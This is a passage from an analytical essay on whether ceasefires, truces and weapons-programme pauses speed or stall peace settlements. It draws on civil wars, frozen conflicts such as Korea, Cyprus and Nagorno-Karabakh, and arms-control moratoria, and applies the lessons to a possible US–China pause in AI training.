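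- without a ceasefire: 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5%

Ceasefires would seem to nearly double the chance of peace, even though the mediators had caused the whole increase. The comparison could also understate the effect of ceasefires if the most violent wars have the most ceasefires and are the hardest to settle. Causation can also run both ways, since progress in the talks helps a ceasefire hold and a ceasefire that holds can help the talks. Clayton and colleagues consider this a serious limit on what statistics can show, and they compared individual peace processes in detail instead.

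Several studies measure how ceasefires affect violence, which is easier to measure than their effect on peace agreements. *Windows of peace* (2023) finds that ceasefires have only a marginal effect on violence overall, and a larger one in places with recent fighting. Night-time light, a rough measure of economic activity, rose by 5.5% when a ceasefire took effect, but the gain was temporary. Other statistical work finds a clearer fall in violence. If the average ceasefire does little to stop the fighting, it can't do much to relieve the pressure to negotiate or to reduce hatred, and the arguments on both sides of this debate are about the minority of ceasefires that hold.

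Clayton and Sticher's *The Logic of Ceasefires in Civil War* examines how the design of a written ceasefire affects how long the violence stops. In the version of this analysis in Sticher's thesis, ceasefires with rules for demobilising fighters last longest, followed by monitored ceasefires, and those that consist only of promises break down soonest. Monitoring seems to help, but parties are also more likely to accept it when they already want the ceasefire to last. Even a long ceasefire may not lead to a peace agreement.

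None of these studies estimates how a ceasefire changes the chance of a peace agreement. Sticher and Vuković (2021) come closest to testing this in *Bargaining in intrastate conflicts*, which compares six peace processes. They expected opponents to keep using violence to press for better terms after talks began, but to stop or sharply reduce it before reaching an agreement.

| Conflict | Period of talks | Length | At the start | Before the agreement |
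|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | February 2012 to November 2016 | 4 years 9 months | Fighting | Bilateral ceasefire |
| Indonesia (Aceh) | January 2000 to August 2005 | 5 years 7 months | Fighting | Informal halt |
| Nepal | August 2001 to November 2006 | 5 years 3 months | Ceasefire | Bilateral ceasefire |
| Philippines (Mindanao) | January 1997 to March 2014 | 17 years 2 months | Fighting | Bilateral ceasefire |
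| Senegal (Casamance) | November 2000 to December 2004 | 4 years 1 month | Ceasefire | Informal halt |
| Sudan (north and south) | June 2002 to January 2005 | 2 years 7 months | Ceasefire in one region | Bilateral ceasefire |

Both expectations held in all six processes. The fall in violence at the end is the more interesting result, because the parties could have escalated at the last minute to get better terms. It supports Sticher's claim that constant pain is not enough to bring negotiators to a settlement. But violence might also have fallen because the talks were going well. And because all six processes led to an agreement, the comparison can't show how often a similar lull comes before talks fail.

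The dates are also evidence against a simple link between early ceasefires and slow talks. Sudan's government and the southern rebels agreed to a ceasefire across the whole conflict area within months of starting to negotiate, yet their talks took about two years less than those in Colombia, where the two sides kept fighting. Such comparisons are rough because deciding when a negotiation began takes judgement. If the Mindanao talks are dated from August 2011, when the Philippine president met the rebel leader, they took less than three years and the ceasefire never formally broke down. That would contradict what Sticher and Vuković expected.

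### Colombia: talks during a war

Colombia's government and the FARC, a left-wing guerrilla movement, had been at war for about half a century when they began exploratory talks in 2012. In an earlier peace process the government had given the FARC a demilitarised zone, and many Colombians believed that the guerrillas had used it to strengthen their forces. President Juan Manuel Santos therefore rejected a bilateral ceasefire. Sticher notes that when Santos confirmed the talks in August 2012, he stressed that military operations would continue until there was an agreement. The FARC wanted both sides to stop fighting but reluctantly accepted his terms.

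The negotiators planned to keep the war out of the talks. This worked while the talks were secret, and they continued even after major offensives by both sides. Once the talks became public, each attack strengthened former president Álvaro Uribe's accusation that Santos was rewarding the FARC for its violence. Late in 2014 the FARC kidnapped a general, and Santos suspended the talks. Sticher attributes the suspension to the public outcry, not to a loss of trust in the FARC's commitment.

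The FARC soon released the general and declared an indefinite ceasefire, and public support for the talks rose. Santos suspended air strikes in March 2015 but ordered them to resume in April, after the FARC committed a major violation of its ceasefire. After a large government offensive in May, the FARC called off its ceasefire, and support for the talks fell to a record low. The FARC declared another ceasefire in July, the government agreed to scale down its operations, and only a handful of deadly incidents followed. The two sides reached an agreement in August 2016 and began a formal bilateral ceasefire at the end of that month.

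Sticher also analysed Santos's and Uribe's tweets. Santos emphasised the future benefits of peace more when the FARC was keeping a ceasefire. Uribe highlighted FARC attacks while they continued and turned to the group's past crimes when they stopped. These patterns and the contrast between the secret and public talks fit her theory that a ceasefire makes concessions easier to defend. Voters still narrowly rejected the agreement in October 2016. The ceasefire held while the negotiators revised the text, and Congress approved the new version the following month.

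Colombia's peace talks also give some support to the case against early ceasefires. The negotiators made considerable progress while the war went on, and nobody could accuse either side of talking just to get a rest from the fighting. But the talks nearly collapsed in their third year as the violence continued, which suggests that fighting had by then become more of an obstacle than a source of pressure.

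### Mindanao: an early ceasefire and 17 years of talks

The Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), a Muslim separatist movement in the southern Philippines, signed a ceasefire with the government in July 1997, half a year after their talks began. It collapsed in 2000, 2003 and 2008. The two sides restored it each time, though the last time took them about a year. They added new provisions to fix earlier failures, and outsiders helped to monitor compliance. They reached a framework agreement in October 2012 and a comprehensive one in March 2014.

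Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that the early ceasefire may have prolonged the talks by removing some of the pressure. But the talks had other problems, such as the return to fighting in 2008 after the Supreme Court blocked an agreement on Moro ancestral land. More war might not have produced a quicker deal either, since the government had tried an "all-out war" in 2000 and was negotiating again by the following year.

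The ceasefire did give the two sides a way to recover from setbacks. In October 2011 the talks were at an impasse and clashes broke out, but the ceasefire survived, and the framework agreement followed a year later. By then the two sides had more than a decade of practice in handling such incidents. A first ceasefire between enemies with no such history would probably be more fragile.

### Myanmar: ceasefires without a settlement

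Myanmar's army, the Tatmadaw, has made ceasefires with many of the country's ethnic armed groups since 1989. It mainly wanted to preserve its dominance, while most of the groups wanted much more autonomy. The ceasefires often suited both sides without settling this dispute. The United Wa State Army, for instance, could run its territory near the Chinese border in relative peace and had little reason to risk that for a political deal. A truce in one region could also free the Tatmadaw to fight in another.

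Ceasefires in Myanmar saved lives, but they made some armed groups more suspicious of the next offer. The Kachin Independence Organization kept a ceasefire from 1994 to 2011 without getting a political settlement. In 2015, several groups refused to sign the government's proposed nationwide ceasefire agreement because they wanted firmer political commitments first. The army seized power in February 2021, and a much wider war followed.

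Myanmar comes closest to the comfortable deadlock that worries Zartman, but the ceasefires may not be the main reason for the lack of a settlement. An army determined to keep its political power might have refused to settle even without them, and the groups that kept fighting didn't get a settlement either.

### What separates the three cases

Clayton and colleagues sort their nine cases by whether the parties shared an interest in stopping the violence and whether they shared an interest in making political progress:

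| | Little shared interest in political progress | Shared interest in political progress |
|---|---|---|
| **Little shared interest in stopping the violence** | Bosnia, Darfur, Syria (national level) | Colombia, El Salvador, Burundi |
| **Shared interest in stopping the violence** | Myanmar, Syria (local truces) | Mindanao, Sudan |

All five processes in the right-hand column produced full peace agreements, with or without an early ceasefire. In the left-hand column, Bosnia got a settlement only after NATO used force, Darfur got one under a deadline that outsiders imposed, and Syria and Myanmar got none. So in these cases, the parties' desire for political progress mattered more than an early end to the fighting.

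Hindsight may explain part of this pattern, but some differences were visible earlier. The FARC had given up on overthrowing the government and wanted to move into politics, and the MILF came to accept self-government within the Philippines. In Myanmar, the aims of the Tatmadaw and the ethnic groups barely overlapped. The FARC and the MILF were also centralised enough to negotiate and enforce a ceasefire. The Tatmadaw faced many groups, and a settlement with one would have left the others fighting.

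By the time their talks succeeded, the parties in Colombia and Mindanao also had reason to think they couldn't win. The Colombian army had greatly weakened the FARC but couldn't defeat it in the remote countryside, and years of war in Mindanao had hurt both sides without either winning. This supports Zartman's view that a stalemate leads parties to negotiate, but not the further claim that the fighting has to continue until they sign.

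Whether warring parties keep fighting during talks seems to depend on who is stronger and how earlier talks or ceasefires went. Colombia's government had the upper hand and remembered the demilitarised zone from the previous talks, so it insisted on continuing the war. El Salvador's rebels had the military initiative and also insisted on fighting during talks. In Mindanao, the ceasefire's earlier success made both sides willing to restore it after each collapse.

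Outside powers can change these choices, but pushing for a ceasefire is risky if the parties don't want one. In Sudan, American pressure helped bring the government into talks and a limited ceasefire that both sides could use. In Darfur, the parties accepted a ceasefire under pressure with no real intention of keeping it. Foreign governments mostly supported the talks in Colombia and Mindanao or stayed out of the way, while international backing for a settlement in Myanmar was less consistent. Myanmar differed from the other two in so many ways that nobody can tell from these cases which difference mattered most.

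## Why do some conflicts stay frozen for decades?

Some ceasefires neither lead to a settlement nor collapse. *The Frozen Conflict Dataset*, by Klosek, Bahenský and colleagues, lists 42 frozen conflicts between 1946 and 2011. It defines a conflict as frozen if the war has stopped but the core dispute is unresolved and there is a real threat that fighting will resume. Of the 42, 25 were between states and 17 were between a state and a self-governing breakaway territory. By 2011, 23 were still frozen, 11 had ended peacefully, four had ended violently and four had withered away.

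The conflicts that ended peacefully took a median of 24 years to do so. Four of them were between China and countries it had fought in the Korean War (Britain, Thailand, the United States and South Korea), and each ended when China established full diplomatic relations with the other country. The conflict between the two Koreas stayed frozen throughout.

### How waiting becomes easier than settling

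A truce makes delay less harmful to the leaders who would have to make concessions. As an invented example, suppose that a settlement is worth 12 a year to a leader during a war, because it would end the losses, but only 3 a year during a truce. The leader expects to stay in office for five years, and making the concessions would lose them support worth 20. Settling is then worth 5 × 12 − 20 = 40 in wartime and 5 × 3 − 20 = −5 under the truce, so the leader puts it off. Each later leader faces the same calculation. Over 50 years of truce, a settlement would have been worth 150, far more than the support lost through concessions, but no leader would have been in office long enough to benefit from making it.

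While a conflict is frozen, people build their lives around the status quo. Settlers move into refugees' houses, breakaway governments hire officials and teachers, and foreign patrons acquire bases they want to keep. Richmond (2025) writes in *A prelude to revisionism* that leaders often use a stalemated peace process to wait for the balance of power to shift in their favour, while outside governments use the apparent calm as cover to reduce their involvement.

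Leaders also struggle to win support for concessions from people who don't want to reward an enemy. Sticher's *Negotiating Peace with Your Enemy* calls this the problem of costly concessions, and her thesis argues that a settlement is politically impossible for democratic leaders if citizens hate the armed group and the conflict doesn't directly affect them. A long truce can shield citizens from the conflict without ending their hatred. The hatred may fade once the violence stops, as Sticher hopes, but voters then also have less reason to accept an unpleasant compromise.

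### Do peacekeepers make a settlement less likely?

UN peacekeepers often arrive after a ceasefire and before a settlement. If a secure truce makes the parties less willing to compromise, agreements should be rarer where peacekeepers are present. Greig and Diehl (2005), in *The Peacekeeping-Peacemaking Dilemma*, tested this on civil wars and on enduring rivalries, meaning pairs of states with at least six military disputes over 20 years or more. For each month they recorded whether peacekeepers were present, whether the parties held mediated or direct talks, and what the talks achieved. Talks counted as a success only if the parties settled at least some of the disputed issues, so a new ceasefire alone didn't qualify.

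| | Rivalries between states | Civil wars |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 48, from 1946 to 1996 | 150, from 1946 to 1999 |
| Cases with UN peacekeepers at some point | 10 | 22 |
| Talks when peacekeepers were present | Less mediation and less direct negotiation | No consistent change |
| Success of those talks | Full settlements less likely, most clearly in direct negotiation | No clear change |
| Talks when violence broke out despite the peacekeepers | Fewer still | Fewer |

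Peacekeeping has a large effect on mediation between rivals. Rivals held mediated talks in 275 of the 18,020 months, or about 1.5%. Greig and Diehl's two statistical models imply that peacekeepers would lower that chance to between 0.35% and 0.7% for an average pair. Over ten years, the pair would go from about two months with mediation to less than one.

Greig and Diehl's results don't clearly show whether this happens because peacekeepers make the lack of an agreement easier to bear or because they stop the two sides from learning through battle. Neither explains why failed peacekeeping was followed by even fewer talks than fighting without peacekeepers. Greig and Diehl also point out that UN missions usually have six-month mandates, but the Security Council renews them so regularly that the parties feel no deadline.

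The main doubt about the study is that the UN may send peacekeepers to the disputes that are hardest to settle, which would produce few agreements even without them. Greig and Diehl reply that all enduring rivalries are hard to settle, and they control for past wars and the severity of earlier disputes. Their statistical correction addresses the possibility that talks happen in the months when they are most likely to succeed, but it doesn't model how the UN chooses where to send troops. Only ten rivalries had peacekeepers, so a few unusual disputes could also drive the results. Two of the ten, Turkey's rivalries with Greece and with Cyprus, are counted because of the same operation in Cyprus.

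The estimated size of the strongest effect, on full settlements through direct negotiation, also deserves little confidence. The model estimates a correlation of 0.999 between the unmeasured influences on whether negotiations happen and those on whether they succeed, and a figure so close to the maximum often means that the data can't separate the two. The civil war results are uncertain because only 17 rounds of talks in the data produced a full agreement.

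Peacekeeping doesn't rule out a settlement. Egypt and Israel signed their peace treaty in March 1979 while UN troops were still in Sinai. Beardsley (2013), in *The UN at the peacemaking-peacebuilding nexus*, concludes that active UN involvement during a conflict, combined with peacekeeping, can promote long-term stability. This fits Greig and Diehl's results, because a conflict can be stable without being settled.

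### Korea since 1953

Armistice talks in Korea began in July 1951, when the front had settled close to the pre-war border. They took two years, largely because of a dispute over prisoners. The armistice recommended a political conference within three months. Delegates met in Geneva in 1954 but couldn't agree on how to reunify the country, and no peace treaty followed.

South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, liked the truce least. He wanted to unify Korea by force and refused to sign. The United States persuaded him to go along with it by offering a defence treaty and aid, which made it easier for him to live without a settlement. North Korea had also failed to unify the country, but its government survived and its allies helped it rebuild. Divided families had much less reason to be content than either government. More than 130,000 South Koreans have registered for reunions with relatives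 in the North, and most of them have since died.

The balance of power in Korea kept shifting. The armistice banned bringing in additional weapons, but the United States renounced that rule in 1957, accusing the North of breaking it. It brought nuclear weapons into the South the next year and withdrew them in 1991. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006. The North's economy kept pace with the South's until around the 1970s, but the South's is now dozens of times larger.

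These changes made a settlement harder to design, since a treaty would now have to deal with a North Korean nuclear arsenal that didn't exist in 1953. But none of them gave either side a way to win without heavy losses. North Korean artillery can reach Seoul, and an attack on the South would bring in the United States. Fear of another war has helped keep Korea's truce in place at least as much as the comfort of peace has.

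### Cyprus since 1974

Greek and Turkish Cypriots shared a government for three years before it broke down in 1963. UN peacekeepers arrived in 1964. In July 1974, Greece's military rulers backed a coup by nationalists who wanted to unite the island with Greece. Turkey invaded, and by the ceasefire in mid-August it held more than a third of Cyprus. Roughly 160,000 Greek Cypriots fled south, and most of the Turkish Cypriots in the south later moved north.

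Turkey was comfortable with this outcome, since its troops controlled the territory it wanted. Greek Cypriots had lost homes and land, but their government kept its international recognition and their economy recovered. Turkish Cypriots were safer than before 1974 but lived in a state that only Turkey recognised and that depended on Turkish money.

Turkey remained far stronger militarily, but the political balance shifted when Cyprus applied to join the European Union. In 1999, EU leaders decided not to make a settlement a precondition for membership. In April 2004, both communities voted on a UN plan to reunite the island. About 65% of Turkish Cypriots voted for it and 76% of Greek Cypriots voted against it. Cyprus joined the EU a week later anyway, with EU law suspended in the north.

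Greek Cypriots had other objections to the plan, including that it let some Turkish troops stay and limited refugees' right to return. But they would now join the EU even without an agreement, while the Turkish Cypriots would remain isolated. The Turkish Cypriots, who were worse off under the freeze, voted to end it. Another attempt at a settlement failed at Crans-Montana in Switzerland in 2017, and Richmond notes that the UN then let its envoy's post lapse.

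### Nagorno-Karabakh from 1994 to 2023

The ceasefire of May 1994 left Armenian forces in control of Nagorno-Karabakh, five surrounding districts of Azerbaijan and parts of two more. More than half a million Azerbaijanis had fled their homes. The Armenians had most of what they had fought for and meant to trade the surrounding districts for recognition of Karabakh's status. Broers describes in *The limits of leadership* how this tied the future of the districts to the question of status, so the negotiators could settle neither.

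Leaders on both sides took hard-line positions to win support at home. Armenia's first president, Levon Ter-Petrosyan, argued publicly in 1997 for a compromise, warning that time was not on Armenia's side. His own ministers forced him to resign a few months later. In 2005 Broers judged that renewed violence was as likely as a peaceful resolution.

Ter-Petrosyan was right that time favored Azerbaijan. It grew rich on oil and gas, and by the early 2010s it was spending more on its armed forces than Armenia's government spent on everything. Fighting in April 2016 killed some 30 people by the first count and more by later ones. Foreign Affairs' *Unfrozen Conflict in Nagorno-Karabakh* (2016) called it the bloodiest clash since the ceasefire. In September 2020 Azerbaijan attacked with Turkish support and Israeli and Turkish drones. It recaptured much of its lost territory in 44 days, and about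 7,000 soldiers died.

Russia then brokered a new ceasefire and sent nearly 2,000 peacekeepers, but they did not stop Azerbaijan from blockading Karabakh from December 2022 or from seizing the rest of it in a one-day offensive in September 2023. More than 100,000 Armenians, almost the whole population, fled within days. In August 2025 Armenia and Azerbaijan initialled a peace treaty in Washington. They came close to agreement only after one side had won, which fits Min's findings.

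### Do outsiders cause conflicts to freeze?

In her thesis, Sticher links frozen conflicts to ceasefires that outsiders impose and enforce rather than ones the parties choose. She reasons that a party unhappy with the status quo won't give up its ability to fight until the main issues are settled. If talks stall, it will go back to war, so a ceasefire the parties chose should either lead to a settlement or break down. Her theory is about wars within states and excludes cases where one side has surrendered.

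| Ceasefire | Origin | Who upheld it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1953 | The warring powers negotiated it, but South Korea refused to sign | The armies on both sides, including American troops | A freeze of more than 70 years |
| Cyprus, 1974 | Turkey stopped after taking the territory it wanted | Turkish troops and UN peacekeepers | A freeze of about 50 years |
| Karabakh, 1994 | The parties agreed, with Russian mediation | The parties, without peacekeepers | A freeze of 26 years, then war |
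| Karabakh, 2020 | Russia brokered it after Azerbaijan's victory | Russian peacekeepers | Collapse within three years |

Cyprus fits her claim well. Korea fits it only partly. The United States pressed its ally South Korea to accept the truce and then helped enforce it, but the conflict is between states, and Clayton and colleagues warn that ceasefires may work differently when each side can withdraw to its own territory.

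In Karabakh, nearly the opposite of what Sticher expects happened. The ceasefire that the parties upheld on their own froze the conflict for a generation, while the one with foreign peacekeepers soon collapsed. Azerbaijan eventually went back to war over the stalled talks, as she predicts, but a prediction that allows for a 26-year wait is hard to distinguish from a theory of frozen conflicts. Sticher could reply that Azerbaijan had lost so badly by 1994 that its consent was nearly a surrender. That is reasonable, but most parties accept a truce under some pressure, so observers would need to decide in advance how much pressure makes a truce count as imposed. The United Wa State Army's long truce with Myanmar's government, which the two sides made directly, also fits her theory poorly.

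A simpler explanation is that a freeze lasts while the party that dislikes it can't expect to do better by fighting. That can be because of foreign enforcement, as with Turkish troops in Cyprus, a heavy defeat, or the prospect of a ruinous war. The Russian peacekeepers in Nagorno-Karabakh made little difference because they weren't prepared to fight Azerbaijan.

Applied to AI, Sticher's reasoning suggests that a pause chosen by both the United States and China would not last for decades without a treaty, because the less satisfied country would leave. Azerbaijan's example suggests that that country might instead wait and build up its strength, for instance by adding chips and power stations if the pause covered only training.

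### Could decades without war be worth more than a treaty?

A frozen conflict is a failure only if a treaty was available and would have held. In 1999, leading UN members refused to send peacekeepers to the Congo until the warring parties had a peace agreement. Greig and Diehl note that many civilians died before the agreement came, and that it didn't hold for long. Rwanda's government and rebels signed a full peace agreement in August 1993, eight months before the genocide began. The Korean War killed more than two million people in three years. The armistice that stopped it has outlasted many peace treaties, and under it South Korea became a rich democracy.

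Richmond objects that stalemates often lead to war in the longer term, as in Ukraine. Caspersen (2015), in *The Challenges of Solving 'Frozen' Conflicts*, cited Karabakh and two conflicts in Georgia as warnings to anyone who hoped the Minsk ceasefire would lead to a settlement in Ukraine. Russia launched its full-scale invasion seven years later. But in Klosek and colleagues' data, only four of the 19 frozen conflicts that had ended by 2011 ended violently, and two of those were the American and British conflicts with Iraq, which both ended with the 2003 invasion.

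Even in Karabakh, the 2020 war killed about half as many people as the fighting of 1993 and 1994. If only deaths are counted, 26 years of uneasy truce were probably better than continuing the first war until someone was ready to sign a settlement. But the Armenians would have done better with the compromise Ter-Petrosyan wanted in 1997, when they still had seven districts to trade.

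## What happened to arms talks when the programmes were paused?

Unlike a ceasefire, an AI pause would stop rivals from building something rather than from fighting. Governments have paused weapons programmes before. The nuclear powers suspended their bomb tests while they negotiated a ban between 1958 and 1961, and most of them did so again in the 1990s. Four of them have also stopped making plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons. The naval powers of 1921, by contrast, kept building battleships until they agreed on a treaty.

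### The Washington Naval Conference, 1921–22

After the First World War, the United States continued a naval building programme that Congress had authorised in 1916. Japan planned a fleet of eight new battleships and eight battle cruisers. Britain had tried a pause at the end of the war, cancelling three large warships in the hope that the Americans would slow down too. They didn't, according to John Maurer's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), and by early 1921 the British government had reluctantly decided to build again.

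The cost and danger of this race were the immediate reason the United States called a conference, according to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021). The Gisborne Times' *World Politics* (1921) reported in October that some American senators would urge President Harding to stop work on warships during the talks as "a simple act of good faith". But building continued, and the US Navy launched the battleship *West Virginia* a week after the conference opened on 12 November.

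Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed a pause in his opening speech, which appears in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921). Under his plan, the United States, Britain and Japan would scrap the battleships and battle cruisers they were building and start no more for at least ten years. Hughes said that no country should have to make such sacrifices alone. Less than three months later, on 6 February 1922, the powers signed a treaty that fixed the American, British and Japanese battle fleets in the ratio 10:10:6. The treaty had no inspectors, but battleships take years to build and are hard to hide.

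Each government knew that the race would go on if the talks failed. Britain expected to fall to third place. Harding told a journalist that if the others wanted a race, "the United States is going to go to it". An early pause might have removed this kind of pressure.

The race also made the deal harder to reach. Japan hurried to finish the battleship *Mutsu* and insisted on keeping it, so Britain and the United States each claimed two more modern battleships in return. Maurer estimates that after another year, seven more large American ships would have been over half finished and politically harder to scrap. Senators who wanted a pause during the conference therefore had a practical argument as well as a moral one.

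The naval race was probably not a hurting stalemate. Even the British Admiralty thought the United States could stay ahead in an all-out competition. Harding's main obstacle was that many voters and members of Congress didn't want to pay for more ships. He wanted an offer generous enough that, if other countries refused it, Congress would support his building programme. The conference also dealt with disputes over China and replaced Britain's alliance with Japan, which made naval limits easier to accept.

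Bruce Berkowitz, who studied arms control in the 1980s, argued that domestic politics would have stopped the battleship race even without a treaty. Maurer replies that most informed observers in 1921 expected any agreement to let the United States finish its 1916 programme. Hughes surprised them by proposing much deeper cuts. If Maurer is right, the pressure of the race brought the three powers to Washington but didn't determine what they signed.

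In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht uses the conference to argue that governments reach agreements only after political incentives shift. The naval race continued for years after the war, despite its cost and the good arguments against it. In his account, it stopped only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. He thinks governments might likewise act on AI once the race starts to hurt the leading countries, or after a serious attack, but are very unlikely to agree on broad rules beforehand. He therefore recommends preparing narrow proposals that leaders could adopt quickly in a crisis.

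Leicht doesn't discuss whether a pause would delay the shift he is waiting for. It might, if it made the race less costly. But the two governments would probably agree to a mutual pause only if their incentives had already changed a good deal, in which case a treaty might be possible too. He also overstates Britain's weakness, since its leaders disliked the cost of new battleships but were preparing to pay it. And American incentives changed partly because Senator William Borah and others campaigned for disarmament, so advocates of an agreement can do more than wait for a crisis.

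The 1922 treaty left cruisers and submarines largely uncontrolled, and the powers began to compete in those instead. They failed to agree on cruiser numbers at Geneva in 1927 but succeeded in London in 1930. The competition gave them a reason to keep negotiating, though they might have avoided that competition if the 1922 treaty had limited all warships.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

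On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting nuclear tests and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the Americans were about to begin one. McDonnell (2023) writes in *Working with the Adversary* that President Eisenhower went ahead with the American series and enlarged it because he thought he might announce a pause afterwards.

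That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret tests. According to Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, the scientists concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks would open in Geneva. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October and two more in early November. After that, the three countries stopped testing for almost three years.

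Nobody verified the moratorium. The planned monitoring posts had not been built, so each side relied on its own instruments and spies. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

Some American officials worried that the talks would drag on while testing was paused. In October 1959 Douglas Dillon, a senior State Department official, warned that if they did, the Soviet Union would get "a de facto uncontrolled cessation of nuclear tests". The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted the Americans to stop testing but didn't want foreign inspectors in his country. An unverified pause stopped the American tests without letting inspectors in, so he had less reason to sign a treaty that would also require inspections.

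Even so, Khrushchev made concessions during the pause. In April 1959 he offered to allow a limited number of inspections. In July his negotiators accepted ten Western proposals for detecting tests at high altitude, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. In March 1960 he accepted the outline of a treaty that would ban all but the smallest underground tests, which the parties would suspend without verification. The two main questions left that spring were how many inspections each country would allow and how long the suspension of small tests would last. The leaders might have settled them at the Paris summit in May, but it collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May.

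The moratorium was uncomfortable for the United States. Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate* reported that it had delayed a smaller warhead for the Minuteman missile, and the Pentagon pressed constantly to resume testing. This pressure strengthened the people who wanted to end the pause and didn't make the government more willing to compromise on inspections. During an AI pause, pressure from companies and armed forces would probably also strengthen those who want to end it.

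Disagreement over verification probably best explains the failure. In January 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser told him that the proposed network might miss underground tests smaller than 20 kilotons, rather than five. The United States therefore wanted many more posts or inspections. Burr and Montford note that this pessimistic estimate later proved wrong. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He would have had this reason to keep them out whether or not testing continued.

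Eisenhower's *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* said that the United States would be free to test after 31 December 1959 but would give notice before it did. Neither side tested for another 20 months. When President Kennedy met Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, Khrushchev threatened Western access to Berlin and refused to allow more than three inspections a year. Kennedy then began looking for a way to leave the talks that would put the blame on the Soviet Union.

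The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. The United States began an underground series two weeks later, but it had prepared so hastily that the tests produced little useful data. It didn't resume atmospheric testing until the following spring. A country that keeps its programme ready to restart can therefore protect itself against a rival's sudden exit, but the rival may doubt that it intends to keep the pause.

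Between them, the two countries carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* attributes the treaty they signed with Britain in August 1963 to public fear of the fallout. This would support the case against a pause, because the parties failed to agree while they weren't testing and succeeded after they had started again. But the treaty covered only tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and the West had been offering much the same deal for years:

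| Western offer of a ban that left out underground tests | Soviet and American testing in the atmosphere | Soviet answer |
|---|---|---|
| April 1959 | Both had stopped | No |
| September 1961 | The Soviet Union had just resumed | No |
| August 1962 | Both were testing | No |
| Summer 1963 | Both had stopped again | Yes |

Khrushchev refused the offer twice while testing was under way, which is hard to explain if renewed testing was what the negotiations needed. By 1963 he had been through the Cuban missile crisis and was quarrelling openly with China, which opposed the treaty. On 10 June Kennedy also promised unilaterally that the United States would not be the first to resume tests in the atmosphere, and the negotiators finished the text within seven weeks. Fear of fallout may still have mattered, since people remembered the tests of the previous two years.

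The 1963 treaty avoided the dispute over inspectors by permitting underground tests, which the superpowers then carried out routinely. It also removed much of the fallout that had worried the public. A ban on all tests took another 33 years, partly because fewer people were demanding one and both governments wanted to keep improving their weapons.

### The test moratoria of the 1990s

The Soviet Union declared a new moratorium in October 1991, and France followed in April 1992. The US Congress imposed a nine-month halt to American tests through a law that President George H. W. Bush signed in October 1992. The law then allowed up to 15 more tests, mainly to check that weapons were safe and reliable, before banning all tests after 30 September 1996 unless another country tested. President Clinton extended the moratorium and never used the 15 tests. Britain had to stop as well, because it tested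 its weapons in Nevada.

As in 1958, no international inspectors checked that the countries kept their word. But seismology had improved a great deal and the Cold War was over, so undetected cheating was harder and less frightening.

Talks on a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that works by consensus. India blocked the final text in August 1996, objecting that it didn't commit the nuclear powers to disarm and couldn't take effect without India's ratification. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September. Countries began signing on 24 September, six days before the American cut-off.

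The United States, Russia and Britain did not test during these talks, so a pause by leading powers doesn't always stop them from finishing a treaty. But China kept testing until July 1996, and France broke its moratorium to carry out six tests between September 1995 and January 1996. The French tests caused protests around the world, which may have added to the pressure for a ban. Both countries, though, mainly wanted to collect data before they gave up testing, much as the Americans and Soviets had in 1958.

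The negotiators also had advantages that Eisenhower and Khrushchev lacked. The United States had already carried out more than 1,000 tests and was developing computer simulations and laboratory experiments to replace them, so it was giving up less. In May 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to extend it indefinitely and, as part of the bargain, called for a test ban by 1996. This gave the nuclear powers a diplomatic reason to finish, besides the American cut-off date.

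The treaty has never entered into force, because that requires ratification by 44 named countries, including India, Pakistan, North Korea, China and the United States. The US Senate voted against ratification in October 1999. The argument that a pause removes pressure fits ratification better than it fits the talks. The major powers had already stopped testing, so senators could reject the treaty without expecting Russia or China to resume soon. But opponents said they doubted other countries' compliance and wanted to be able to test ageing weapons, and many Republicans also distrusted Clinton. They might have voted the same way if testing had continued.

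### The fissile material moratoria

Nuclear weapons need fissile material, meaning plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Between 1992 and 1996 the United States, Russia, Britain and France each announced that they had stopped making this material for weapons. China has never formally declared a moratorium, though outside experts think it stopped production around 1990. India, Pakistan and North Korea kept producing the material, and Israel probably did too.

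No international body verifies these moratoria as a whole. France dismantled its production plants, and a 1997 agreement lets the United States and Russia monitor each other's closed plutonium reactors.

Clinton proposed a treaty to ban production in September 1993, and in March 1995 the Conference on Disarmament agreed on a mandate to negotiate one. It set up a committee in August 1998 that met for only a few weeks. For most of the next decade, China wanted parallel talks on weapons in space and the United States refused. In 2004 the United States also said that nobody could verify such a treaty effectively. The conference agreed on a work plan in May 2009, but Pakistan then blocked it and has continued to oppose the talks.

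Pakistan's main objection is that India has more fissile material. A treaty that banned only future production would make this advantage permanent, so Pakistan wants the talks to cover existing stocks. Its position hardened after 2008, when the United States and other nuclear suppliers exempted India from their trade restrictions. India could now import uranium for its civilian reactors and save its own for weapons. Pakistan responded by building more plutonium reactors.

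Pakistan never paused, so loss of pressure can't explain its veto. It refuses to negotiate because it is behind and still producing fissile material. A treaty that stopped new AI training but let every country keep its existing chips and models could provoke the same objection from whichever country was behind.

Existing stockpiles help explain the behaviour of the four countries that did pause. In 1996 the United States reported that it had about 100 tonnes of plutonium. At eight kilograms per bomb, a cautious figure, that is enough for about 12,500 bombs, far more than it planned to keep. It therefore lost very little by stopping production, and it loses very little by continuing the pause without a treaty.

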